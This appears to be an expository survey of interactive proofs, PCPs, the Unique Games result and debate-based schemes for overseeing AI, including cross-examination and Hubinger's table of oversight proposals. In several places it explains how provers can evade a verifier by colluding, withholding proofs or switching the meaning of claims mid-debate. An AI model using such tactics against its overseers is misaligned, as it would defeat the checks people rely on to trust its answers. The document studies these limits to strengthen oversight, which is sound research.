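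With this 2026 method, a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that uses polynomial memory and takes up to n^(c × log n) steps, for any constant c, and the prover runs in time polynomial in the length of the computation. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum reached n^((log n)^δ) steps in 2016, for a small constant δ. The next improvement came in 2025, when Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai reached about n^(√(log n / log log n)) steps in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*. For an input of 65,536 bits, and ignoring constants, the 2026 method raises the exponent from 2 to 16.

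A doubly efficient proof for all of PSPACE would have to cover exponentially long computations. Chen and colleagues' verifier takes time polynomial in the memory used and in 2^(√log T), which is too slow when T is 2ⁿ. Work polynomial in T can also be too much for the prover. If it grows as T², a computation of a billion steps requires about 10¹⁸ steps of proving. Sum-check alone requires much less work. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents proofs of language-model training, the prover's work for a product of μ multilinear polynomials in n variables is proportional to μ × 2ⁿ, and it sends n(μ + 1) numbers. With three polynomials and 30 variables, that is about three billion steps (up to a constant factor) and 120 numbers.

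In *zkLLMPoT*, the verifier can't do the final evaluation alone because the polynomial depends on data that only the prover holds. The protocol therefore ends with claims about that data at random points, which the prover has to prove by other means.

### What the verifier can conclude

The error bound for sum-check holds however powerful the prover is, because even a prover that could solve every problem instantly would have to send each polynomial before seeing the challenge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call this guarantee statistical soundness. Computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. *Sable* is an "argument", meaning a protocol with computational soundness.

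Soundness applies only to the exact claim the prover sets out to prove. If the verifier means to check g but leaves out the term yz by mistake, the prover can correctly prove that the sum is 10. A proof that a language model with certain weights produces a certain output doesn't show that the output is true. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that classical interactive proofs assume a computation with a precise mathematical definition, such as a Turing machine. Their example of a task without such a definition is deciding whether every passage of a long contract is correct, which depends on human judgement.

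In sum-check, the prover has almost no freedom in how it proves a true claim. Each round has only one correct polynomial, and a prover that sends any other will probably fail a later check, even though the claim is true. The prover can still withhold the proof, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false. For a yes/no problem in PSPACE, the verifier can then ask for a proof of the opposite answer, but the prover may withhold that too.

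## Reading a few bits of a long proof

The verifier in an interactive proof has to follow the whole conversation. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that a verifier can skip almost all of a written proof if the prover writes it in a suitable code. In the version in *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010), every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier and two constants, c and d. On an input of length n, the verifier tosses at most c × log₂ n coins, uses them to pick at most d positions in the proof, and reads only those bits.

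- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, some proof makes the verifier accept every time.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, the verifier rejects every proof with probability at least 1/2.

The verifier still reads the whole claim, but it reads only d bits of the proof per check, and d stays the same however long the claim and proof are. If it repeats the check twenty times independently, it reads 20d bits of the proof, and the chance that it accepts a false claim falls below one in a million.

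The proof also has polynomial length. The coins can fall in only nᶜ ways, and each leads the verifier to at most d positions, so it can only ever read d × nᶜ different bits of the proof. A verifier without coins could go through all nᶜ outcomes and read all those bits, which is why such proofs cover only problems in NP.

### Why an ordinary proof fails

An ordinary proof of a false claim can contain just one error. In the earlier example, a list of running parities proves whether a string has an odd number of 1s. For a string of a million bits, a dishonest prover can write the correct list up to the middle, flip one entry, and continue consistently from there. Only one of about a million checks fails, so a verifier that makes ten of them at random finds the error about once in 100,000 attempts.

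The remedy is a code in which any two valid strings differ in a large fraction of their positions. The simplest is the Hadamard code, which encodes a string u of n bits as the parities of all 2ⁿ possible selections of its bits. The position of each parity is an n-bit string with a 1 for every bit of u in the selection. For u = 101, the entry at position 110 is the parity of the first two bits, which is 1.

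| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding of 101 with one error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strings 101 and 100 differ in one bit, but their Hadamard encodings differ in four of their eight positions. The Hadamard encodings of any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half of their positions.

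### Testing a table with three reads

A prover might send a table that doesn't encode anything. Valid encodings are exactly the linear functions, meaning tables f for which f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) at all positions x and y. All addition here is modulo 2, bit by bit, so 110 + 011 = 101. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test checks this equation at random:

1. Pick two positions x and y at random.
2. Read f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
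3. Accept if the first two add up to the third.

A linear table always passes the test. If a table differs from every linear function in at least a fraction ε of its positions, the test rejects it with probability at least ε. Wu proves this with Fourier analysis in *Probabilistically checkable proofs (II)*. Each linear function gets a score, equal to the fraction of positions where it agrees with the table minus the fraction where it disagrees. The squares of the scores add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the test's probability of accepting minus its probability of rejecting. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest score times the sum of the squares, and so at most the largest score. Since every linear function disagrees with the table on at least a fraction ε of positions, the largest score is at most 1 − 2ε. The probability of accepting minus the probability of rejecting is therefore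 at most 1 − 2ε, so the test rejects with probability at least ε.

In the last row of the table above, one entry in eight is wrong, so the bound guarantees a rejection rate of at least 12.5%. The encoding of 101 has a score of 3/4. Of the other seven linear functions, four score 1/4 and three score −1/4. The cubes of the eight scores add up to 28/64, so 46 of the 64 pairs (x, y) pass and 18 fail, a rejection rate of about 28%. One failing pair is x = 110 and y = 001, whose entries, 0 and 1, add up to 1, while the entry at 111 is 0.

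Reusing positions lets the verifier run more tests with the same number of reads. If it reads ten random positions and the 45 positions given by their pairwise sums, it can run 45 tests with 55 reads instead of 135. In *A PCP Characterization of NP with Optimal Amortized Query Complexity*, Samorodnitsky and Trevisan show that a linearity test with q reads can have an error of about 2⁻ᑫ, apart from a term of order √q in the exponent. They also prove that no test in a fairly general class does better.

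### Reading around the errors

If only one bit is wrong in a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, the test will almost certainly miss it, and the prover might have put that bit where the verifier needs to look. The verifier handles this with self-correction. To find the value that belongs at position r, it picks a random position s, reads f(r + s) and f(s), and adds them. In a linear table, the sum is f(r).

In the damaged table, the entry at 110 is 0 but should be 1. With s = 011, the verifier reads 0 at position 101 and 1 at position 011, and gets the correct value, 1. This works for six of the eight choices of s and fails for 000 and 110, which make the verifier read the wrong entry. Each of the two positions is random on its own, so if 0.1% of a table is wrong, the corrected value is right at least 99.8% of the time, at every position. The defences against backdoors described earlier query a suspect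 model at random-looking points for the same reason.

### A complete proof

These two tools are enough for a proof of any NP claim that a verifier can test with a constant number of reads. Hansen and Rasmussen start from systems of quadratic equations modulo 2, which can express any NP problem. For example, a gate that computes z = x AND y becomes the equation z + xy = 0. The prover takes a solution u of n bits and writes two Hadamard tables, f for the bits of u and g for all n² products uᵢuⱼ. The verifier does the following:

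1. It runs the linearity test on both tables, often enough to reject with probability 0.9 if either is more than 0.1% away from linear. By the bound above, about 2,300 repetitions per table suffice, whatever the value of n.
2. It checks that g really contains the products of the bits in f. For random selections r and s, f(r) × f(s) must equal the entry of g that adds up uᵢuⱼ for every i in r and j in s. If g encodes anything else, this fails with probability at least 1/4, so a few repetitions expose it.
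3. It tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the chosen ones, and uses g to check the resulting equation. A single variable counts as a product here, because u² = u for a bit.

Step 3 can detect even one violated equation in a million, because u then also violates the sum of a random half of the equations with probability at least 1/2. Freivalds' test catches a wrong matrix product for the same reason. The verifier uses self-correction whenever it needs a particular entry. With enough repetitions of each step, it accepts a false claim at most 40% of the time, and running the whole check twice lowers that limit to 16%.

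This proof is far too long to be practical. With ten variables, g has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The full PCP theorem uses a shorter code based on polynomials, but the verifier has to read more bits of it. The claim that those bits pass the check is a small NP claim, so the prover adds a proof of that claim too. After two rounds of this, the remaining claim is so small that a Hadamard table for it is short enough to be practical.

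### Fixing the proof before the questions

All of this assumes the prover wrote the tables before the verifier chose its positions. A prover that sees the questions first can use a different u each time. In step 3, for example, it only needs a u that satisfies the one combined equation, which is usually easy to find even if the whole system has no solution. The verifier therefore can't simply ask one prover for the bits. There are three standard ways to hold the prover to one table.

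The prover can write the whole proof in a place where the prover can't change it later, and the verifier can look up the positions it wants. Someone then has to store the proof, although the verifier reads almost none of it.

With two provers who can't communicate, nobody has to write the proof down. Suppose the check reads three bits, and any written proof of a false claim would fail it at least half the time. The verifier asks the first prover for all three bits and the second for one of them, chosen at random. The second prover sees only one position, so its replies amount to a fixed written proof. Whenever that proof would fail the check, the first prover can pass only by changing at least one of the three bits, and the verifier catches the mismatch with probability at least 1/3. A false claim therefore fails each round with probability at least 1/6, and the chance that it passes 76 rounds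 is below one in a million. If the provers can secretly communicate, they can coordinate their changes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A polynomial-time verifier can use this method on an exponentially long proof, because it takes only n bits to name one of 2ⁿ positions. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that such verifiers can check exactly the problems in NEXP. This result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. They used the sum-check protocol to test exponentially many conditions at once. Every problem in MIP is also in NEXP, because an exponential-time machine can take the provers' complete strategy tables as its witness and average over the verifier's coin flips.

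Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, explain why one prover can't be treated this way. A single prover sees the whole conversation, so we can work out its best reply one message at a time, which is how a machine with polynomial memory evaluates an interactive proof. A separated prover sees only its own part of the conversation, so it has to give the same reply whenever that part is the same, whatever the verifier asked the other prover. To find the best strategy, we then have to choose a whole table of replies at once.

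Theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, and hence that two provers can prove more than one prover can, but they have no proof. Bouland and colleagues found an oracle relative to which two provers can prove more. They combined their result with *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), which shows that several provers can verify any efficient quantum computation relative to every oracle. According to Computational Complexity, this answered a question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis.

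The third method works with a single prover and needs a hash function, this time to commit the prover to its proof. Joe Kilian described it in 1992:

1. The prover writes out the proof, hashes neighbouring pieces together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short hash remains. It sends this hash, called the root.
2. The verifier picks its positions at random and sends them.
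3. The prover sends the bits at those positions, along with the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

For a proof of 2³⁰ bits, about 134 megabytes, each bit the prover opens comes with 30 hashes. At 256 bits per hash, opening 100 positions takes about 96 kilobytes. To change a bit after sending the root, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, but for a good 256-bit hash function the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find one. Kilian's protocol is therefore a succinct argument, meaning that it needs little communication and is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A prover without that limit could find matching inputs and choose each answer after seeing the question.

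In 1994 Silvio Micali used the Fiat-Shamir transformation to remove the interaction between prover and verifier, so that the hash function also chooses which positions the verifier reads. The verifier must then read more positions, because a forger can retry in private.

### Provers who share quantum entanglement

Two provers who can't talk may still share entangled quantum particles. Measuring the particles doesn't send a message, but it can produce correlations that no pair of ordinary tables could. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved MIP\* = RE, where the star marks entangled provers. RE contains the problems whose yes-answers some algorithm can confirm in finite time. The halting problem is one of them, so two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts, even though no computable function of the program's length bounds how long it may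 run first.

Unlike Lipton's finite-state verifiers, this verifier always finishes, and in polynomial time. But a computer still can't replace the provers by trying all their strategies, as it could with checkable advice, because there is no limit on how much entanglement they may share and the search may never end. Mousavi and Spirig note in *A Quantum Unique Games Conjecture* that the quantum versions of some standard problems are undecidable, but the difficulty of approximating them remains largely unresolved.

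### Why some problems are hard even to approximate

The PCP theorem also limits algorithms that find nearly optimal solutions. Each bit of the proof becomes a variable, and each of the verifier's nᶜ possible checks becomes a fixed number of clauses, say 50. If the claim is true, some proof satisfies all the clauses. If it is false, every proof fails at least half of the checks, and each failed check leaves at least one of its 50 clauses unsatisfied, so at least 1% of all clauses are unsatisfied. An efficient algorithm that could always satisfy more than 99% of the clauses in a satisfiable formula would therefore solve every problem in NP.

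Conversely, once a formula has this gap, an ordinary satisfying assignment serves as a proof, which the verifier can spot-check by reading a few random clauses.

Håstad later found the exact limit for linear equations modulo 2 with three variables each. Random guessing satisfies half of them on average, and Håstad proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish systems in which nearly all the equations can hold together from systems in which barely more than half can. For many other problems, this approach left a gap between the best algorithm and the best hardness proof. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, give the example of Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm achieves at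 least 0.878 of the maximum, but the PCP methods had proved hardness only above 16/17, or about 0.941.

### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed closing such gaps with a special kind of two-prover game. The verifier sends each prover one question, and each replies with a symbol from a fixed alphabet. The game is unique if, for every pair of questions, each reply from one prover leaves exactly one acceptable reply for the other. Suppose the questions are variables, the replies are numbers modulo 5, and one condition is y = x + 2. If the first prover replies 4 for x, the second must reply 1 for y.

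If the provers can win such a game every time, a computer can find a winning strategy. It guesses the value of one variable, follows the conditions to all the connected variables, and tries the next value if it meets a contradiction. In this example, that takes at most five guesses for each connected part. But if even 1% of the conditions have to fail, a chain of several hundred conditions probably includes one that fails, so the method stops working. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games that the provers can almost always win from games that they almost always lose.

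In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of this conjecture, produced by an unreleased AI model. The theorem, as listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026), covers all fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. For each such pair, a polynomial-time procedure turns any 3-SAT formula into a unique game with an alphabet of fixed size. The provers can win this game with probability at least 1 − ε if the formula is satisfiable, and at most δ if it isn't. In the best earlier result, which Fei and colleagues describe, the provers won only half the time when the formula was satisfiable.

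The theorem shows that a very simple check is enough for all of NP, provided that the verifier tolerates an occasional failure by honest provers. This tolerance is unavoidable unless P = NP, because games that the provers can always win are easy to recognise. The theorem doesn't enlarge the set of problems that two provers can prove.

It also follows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat Goemans and Williamson's ratio for Max-Cut by any fixed amount. Nor can one beat by any fixed amount the factor of two that simple algorithms achieve when finding a smallest set of points that touches every line of a graph. OpenAI's release includes separate proofs of both limits that don't use unique games.

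Human researchers had been getting close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof reached Dor Minzer on 11 September and that he and two colleagues then rushed to publish. In their games, one prover's reply determines the other's, but the second prover's reply leaves four possibilities for the first's. Fei and colleagues proved that these games are hard even when the provers can win every time. It follows that colouring a graph with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard, even when three are guaranteed to be enough. The previous proof went only as far as five colours.

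### Knowing that, without knowing why

A Lean version of the Unique Games proof lets a computer check every step. But the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to understand almost none of the new proofs. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found in the paper a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, adds that someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the intended one.

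A verifier that reads 100 bits of a PCP gets even less information. Self-correction lets it look up any bit of the witness, so it can learn that a satisfying assignment makes the seventh variable true, but not how the prover found the assignment or whether the same method would work on another formula. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls a proof "a store of methods" as well as a certificate, and the bits the verifier reads serve only as a certificate.

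Even reading a whole proof may not be enough to understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of Håstad's switching lemma. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began presenting the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, which Fortnow could not give.

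## Two provers who argue against each other

If "true" is read as 1 and "false" as 0, each assignment to a formula's variables is a binary number. A prover can easily show that an assignment satisfies the formula, but nobody knows a short way to show that no larger assignment satisfies it. A second prover with the opposite interest solves this problem. Suppose the question is whether the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1. One prover argues for yes, the other for no, and each sends one assignment without seeing the other's. The verifier throws out any assignment that fails the formula, keeps the larger of what remains, and reads its last digit. If nothing remains, it answers no.

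The formula (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) has two satisfying assignments, 01 and 10, so the right answer is no. The no-prover sends 10. The yes-prover loses whether it sends 01, which is smaller than 10, or 11, which does not satisfy the formula.

Problems of this kind make up the class S₂P, which Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced in the mid-1990s. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, defines it by a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that receives the input and one message from each prover:

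- If the true answer is yes, the yes-prover has a message that makes the verifier accept, whatever the no-prover sends.
- If the true answer is no, the no-prover has a message that makes the verifier reject, whatever the yes-prover sends.

This guarantee is weaker than the soundness in earlier sections, which held against every prover. The verifier is guaranteed to answer correctly only if the prover arguing for the correct answer sends its winning message. If the no-prover in the example also sends 01, through incompetence or collusion, the verifier wrongly answers yes.

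Competition reduces a prover's choice among correct answers. A single prover asked for any route under ten kilometres could pick one that passes its own shop. If two provers compete to name the shortest route, each can steer the verifier only among routes that tie for shortest.

Gajulapalli and colleagues note that S₂P contains every problem that a polynomial-time machine can solve with an NP oracle. Cai proved an upper limit on the class by showing that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can replace both provers without ever making an error. The algorithm builds a list of yes-messages and keeps track of the survivors, which are the no-messages that beat everything on the list. It samples from the survivors and uses the oracle to find a yes-message that beats the whole sample. With high probability this message beats at least half of the survivors, so adding it to the list at least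 halves their number. When few enough remain, the algorithm tests them one by one. If at any point there are no survivors, the answer is yes, and if no yes-message beats the sample, the answer is no. In each case the other side has no winning message, because a winning message would beat every opposing one.

### A stronger Karp–Lipton theorem

The Karp–Lipton argument concerns statements of the form "for every y there is a z such that R(x, y, z) holds". Samik Sengupta noticed that the argument is already a contest between two provers. The yes-prover sends a circuit that it claims finds z, and the no-prover sends a y for which it claims no z exists. The verifier runs the circuit on x and y and accepts if R(x, y, z) holds for the resulting z.

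If the statement is true and SAT has small circuits, one prover can send a correct circuit, which finds a valid z for every y the other prover might send. If the statement is false, the other prover can send a y that has no valid z, so every circuit fails on it. Small circuits for SAT would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy to S₂P. This was the strongest collapse known when Cai wrote.

In *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, Hirsch and Volkovich (2026) prove two new collapses. The deeper one is to a class contained in the other new class and in the two smallest collapse classes known before. In their model, a generator computes advice from the input length alone, a tester certifies it, and a decoder applies it to the input. They also prove that a polynomial-time machine with an oracle for approximate counting can decide every S₂P problem.

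### Taking turns

If the provers alternate and see each other's moves, they can settle any problem in PSPACE. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such debates as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human judge. Their theorem puts a polynomial-time algorithm in the judge's place. Take the statement

There is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes (x or y) and (y or z) and (not-y or not-z) true.

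The yes-prover chooses x and z, the no-prover chooses y, and they move in the order of the quantifiers. The verifier then substitutes the three values into the formula.

| x (yes-prover) | y (no-prover) | z (yes-prover) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | yes-prover wins |
| true | false | true | yes-prover wins |
| false | false | either | no-prover wins |

The statement is true, and the yes-prover can always win by setting x to true and then giving z the opposite value to y. Adding the clause (not-x or z) makes the statement false, and the no-prover wins by giving y the same value as x. If x and y are both true, z would have to be both true and false. If they are both false, the clause (x or y) fails.

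The general proof follows the same pattern. After each move, the rest of the statement is either true or false. If it is true and begins with "there is", the yes-prover has a move that keeps it true. If it is true and begins with "for every", no move by the no-prover can make it false. The yes-prover can therefore keep a true statement true to the end. The no-prover can likewise keep a false statement false. Every PSPACE problem translates into a statement of this kind in polynomial time, so debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Like interactive proofs, it can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to search through all possible debates.

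Unlike the sum-check verifier, this verifier uses no randomness and evaluates the formula only at true and false, so the proof also holds relative to any oracle.

Irving and colleagues show how debate can shorten the work of checking a count. Suppose a prover claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The prover has to divide the seven between 1–8 and 9–16, say as 4 and 3. The opponent picks the half with the false count, 9–16, and the prover divides again, into 1 for 9–12 and 2 for 13–16. After two more divisions, the prover is claiming either that 15 is prime or that 16 is, and the verifier tests that one number. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes 100 divisions and one primality test. But if the opponent had picked 1–8, where the count of 4 was correct, the verifier would not have caught the false total.

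Each extra message appears to add power. If the yes-prover starts and the provers exchange a fixed number n of messages, debates decide exactly the problems in level n of the polynomial hierarchy, so one message gives NP. But with a single prover, any fixed number of messages is no more powerful than two.

### Reading a few bits of the debate

A verifier can judge a debate by reading only part of it. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved a counterpart of the PCP theorem. A verifier that tosses about log n coins and reads a constant number of bits of a debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Some PSPACE-hard quantities are therefore as hard to approximate closely as to compute exactly. One is the number of clauses of a quantified formula that the yes-prover can make true against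 the best opposition. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later shortened the debates. If circuits of size s can judge the ordinary debate, the checkable one has s bits, up to logarithmic factors.

Without coins, a verifier needs a few more bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circuit with s gates has a debate in which the verifier reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. In one such debate, the yes-prover writes down the value of every gate, and the no-prover names one gate whose value it says is wrong. The verifier reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

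Some problems in P might need more bits than this formula gives for small circuits. Proving that one of them needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it has no circuit with fewer than 8n gates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out would be a new circuit lower bound.

### When the provers can't see each other's messages

In a refereed game, two opposed provers each exchange private messages with the verifier. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian showed in the 1990s that refereed games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of questions and answers, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds.

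Privacy makes the game more like poker than chess, and a prover may do best by choosing its messages at random. As with separated provers who cooperate, we can't work out the best strategy one message at a time. But here one side's gain is the other's loss, which lets an exponential-time algorithm solve the whole game. Random messages may help even when the verifier asks no questions. The *RG(1)* entry in a copy of the Complexity Zoo, an online list of complexity classes, describes this case as a randomised version of S₂P.

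Kol and Raz apply refereed games to cloud computing. A client hires two competing clouds to evaluate a circuit, and gets the right answer with high probability if at least one of them is honest. For a circuit of depth d and a protocol with r rounds, the communication is proportional to the r-th root of d, up to factors that grow slowly with the circuit's size. At a depth of one million, a one-round protocol needs about a million units of communication, and a three-round protocol needs about a hundred. The single-prover GKR protocol needs about a million units and about a million rounds.

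### Cross-examination

A prover in an ordinary debate can change its story partway through. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, saw this happen in 2019 when people debated physics puzzles before a judge who didn't know the answers. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase but without making the water spill, or the ice and air together, whose displacement stays the same. The debater could always switch to whichever meaning the opponent wasn't attacking. The team's early debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

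The remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later part of the debate, and the debater can quote its answer to the judge.

In the formal model, this raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Take a formula with exponentially many variables and clauses of three literals each, which is too long to write down, and a short program that produces any clause on request. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is one of the hardest problems in NEXP. The provers can settle it as follows:

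1. The yes-prover claims that the formula is satisfiable.
2. The no-prover names one clause.
3. The no-prover asks three copies of the yes-prover, all made before step 2, for the value of one variable each.
4. The verifier rejects if these values make the clause false.

A yes-prover that heard the clause first could invent three values that satisfy it. The copies have heard nothing, so their answers amount to a fixed assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, the yes-prover can use a satisfying assignment, and no clause will fail. If it isn't, every assignment makes some clause false, and a no-prover that can predict the copies' answers will name that clause. Answering at random doesn't help the copies, because the no-prover can treat the more frequent answer for each variable as the assignment and repeat its questions until it gets those answers.

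Cooperating provers also reach NEXP, but their verifier has to find the inconsistency itself, using random questions and sum-check. With competing provers, the opponent points it out. The drawback is that each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own, and worried that this could make training unstable.

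### A catalogue of oversight proposals

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) extended this kind of analysis to other proposals for supervising AI. Hubinger assumes that the human supervisor can solve exactly the problems in P, that the trained models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the human can consult them during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer, even if the human can't check it.

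| Proposal | What training rewards | Class accessed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | copying the human's answers | P |
| Debate | winning the argument | PSPACE |
| Amplification | copying the answers of a human who can consult the model | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | high ratings from a human who can consult the model | EXP |
| Market making | for one model, predicting the human's verdict; for another, changing that prediction with arguments | EXP |
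| Debate with cross-examination | winning, with access to the opponent's earlier copies | NEXP |

These are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach further. Hubinger first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling at PSPACE, and a reader then proved in a comment that they reach EXP. To find the output of an exponentially long computation, the human breaks the problem into questions such as "What is in memory cell i at time t?" Both i and t fit in a polynomial number of digits, even though t can be exponentially large. The answer depends on a few cells at time t − 1, so the human asks the model about those and works out one step. At time 0, the human can read the answer off the input. If the model copies the human perfectly, its answers are right at time 0, hence at time 1, and so on up to the end.

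If messages may contain pointers to texts too long for the human to read, amplification and market making can handle every problem that an algorithm can solve at all. The human opens only the part needed for the next step.

### Does optimal play describe anything we could build?

Another reader of Hubinger's post objected that these results may not apply to real systems:

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
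2. With optimal models, the proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So we can't build models that play optimally.
4. The existing arguments for the proposals' safety are about optimal play.
5. So those arguments don't establish that the models we actually train would be safe.

Taken literally, premise 1 is false, since a laptop can solve many problems outside P when the inputs are small. It is plausible as a claim about how the work grows with input size. But P is a poor description of human ability. One commenter said they could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers. They preferred to treat P as a stand-in for whatever the human can do. Premise 1 would then mean that no machine can solve problems that people can't, which is much harder to believe.

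For debate, premise 2 depends on P being smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. For the proposals that reach EXP, it follows from the theorem that P is smaller than EXP. The objector added that Hubinger's proofs assume the human can consult an optimal model, which premise 1 rules out.

Hubinger accepted the gist of the argument, including that conclusions about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones. He thought this didn't necessarily count against the proposals, because researchers can look for guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. The objection still applies to the catalogue itself, which offers no such guarantee. In the amplification proof, for instance, a single wrong answer can spread to every later step of an exponentially long computation. Irving and colleagues had already described their complexity results as "analogies only". In *Scalable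 AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that an honest prover can win with polynomially many steps.

A verifier that can't assume good play learns much less from a debate. In the three-variable example, a yes-prover that opens with "x false" can lose even though the statement is true. A win for the yes-prover after "y true" doesn't show what would have happened after "y false". To prove the statement without relying on the no-prover's skill, the yes-prover would have to show a winning reply to each move. If the no-prover makes 50 such choices, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sequences to cover. A short record that proves a yes-answer however badly the provers played is a witness. Without the assumption of optimal play, a polynomial-time verifier can therefore confirm yes-answers only for problems in NP.

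## Proofs that depend on human judgement

A verifier can compute whether an assignment satisfies a formula, but whether a contract is fair depends on a reader's judgement. We can ask the reader questions, but we can't write their judgement down as a formula. The usual model represents it as an oracle, J, which answers yes-or-no questions from both the prover and the verifier. The model treats every answer from J as correct, so a proof that relies on J shows only what the reader would conclude, which may be wrong.

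The reader's time is valuable, so the verifier should ask them as few questions as possible. In Chen, Kalai and Xi's contract example, a person without help would have to read every passage to produce a single training label for a language model.

### Where sum-check fails

Suppose a contract has four passages, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the reader accepts all of them except 10. A prover might use sum-check to show that J(x, y) adds up to 3 over the four passages. By the end, the verifier has picked two random numbers, say x = 3 and y = 5, and has to find J(3, 5) itself, but no passage has that number, so the reader has nothing to judge.

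The verifier could use the multilinear extension of J instead, which is 1 − x + xy and equals 13 at this point. But to get that value from the reader's verdicts, it has to compute

8 × J(0, 0) − 10 × J(0, 1) − 12 × J(1, 0) + 15 × J(1, 1).

This takes all four verdicts, and for a contract with 10,000 passages it would take all 10,000.

No other protocol with a single prover can fully replace sum-check here. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof relative to a random oracle, which is a black box whose answers are fixed by independent coin tosses. One such problem is parity, which is deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of n bits. A machine with polynomial memory can go through every question and keep track of the parity, but a polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of them. Changing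 a single answer changes the parity, and the verifier will almost certainly not query that answer.

IP = PSPACE therefore doesn't relativise. Chen, Kalai and Xi report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute expects an interactive proof result to matter for AI safety only if it relativises, because human judgement acts as an oracle in the protocol. This is a rule of thumb, and it applies only where a person or something equally opaque does the judging. If the judge is a program or a neural network with known weights, the verifier can turn it into polynomials and use sum-check. Someone may also find a useful exception, since methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. A result can also relativise without being useful. A shared oracle models what human judgement can and can't settle, but modelling the limits of the AI's own judgement requires a second oracle.

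### Why debate still works

The verifier in a debate needs the reader's judgement only on actual inputs, not the value of a polynomial extension at points such as 3 or 5. Suppose the claim is "there is a summary such that, for every passage, the reader agrees that the summary fits the passage". One prover writes a summary, the other picks a passage, and the verifier asks the reader whether the two fit. If the claim is true, the first prover can write a summary that the reader will accept for any passage, whatever rule the reader follows. This is why the proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE holds relative to every oracle.

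The same pattern holds for NEXP. The proof that two separated, cooperating provers let a verifier decide every problem in NEXP uses sum-check, and the result fails relative to a random oracle. But if the provers compete and can cross-examine each other, the verifier can decide every problem in NEXP relative to any oracle.

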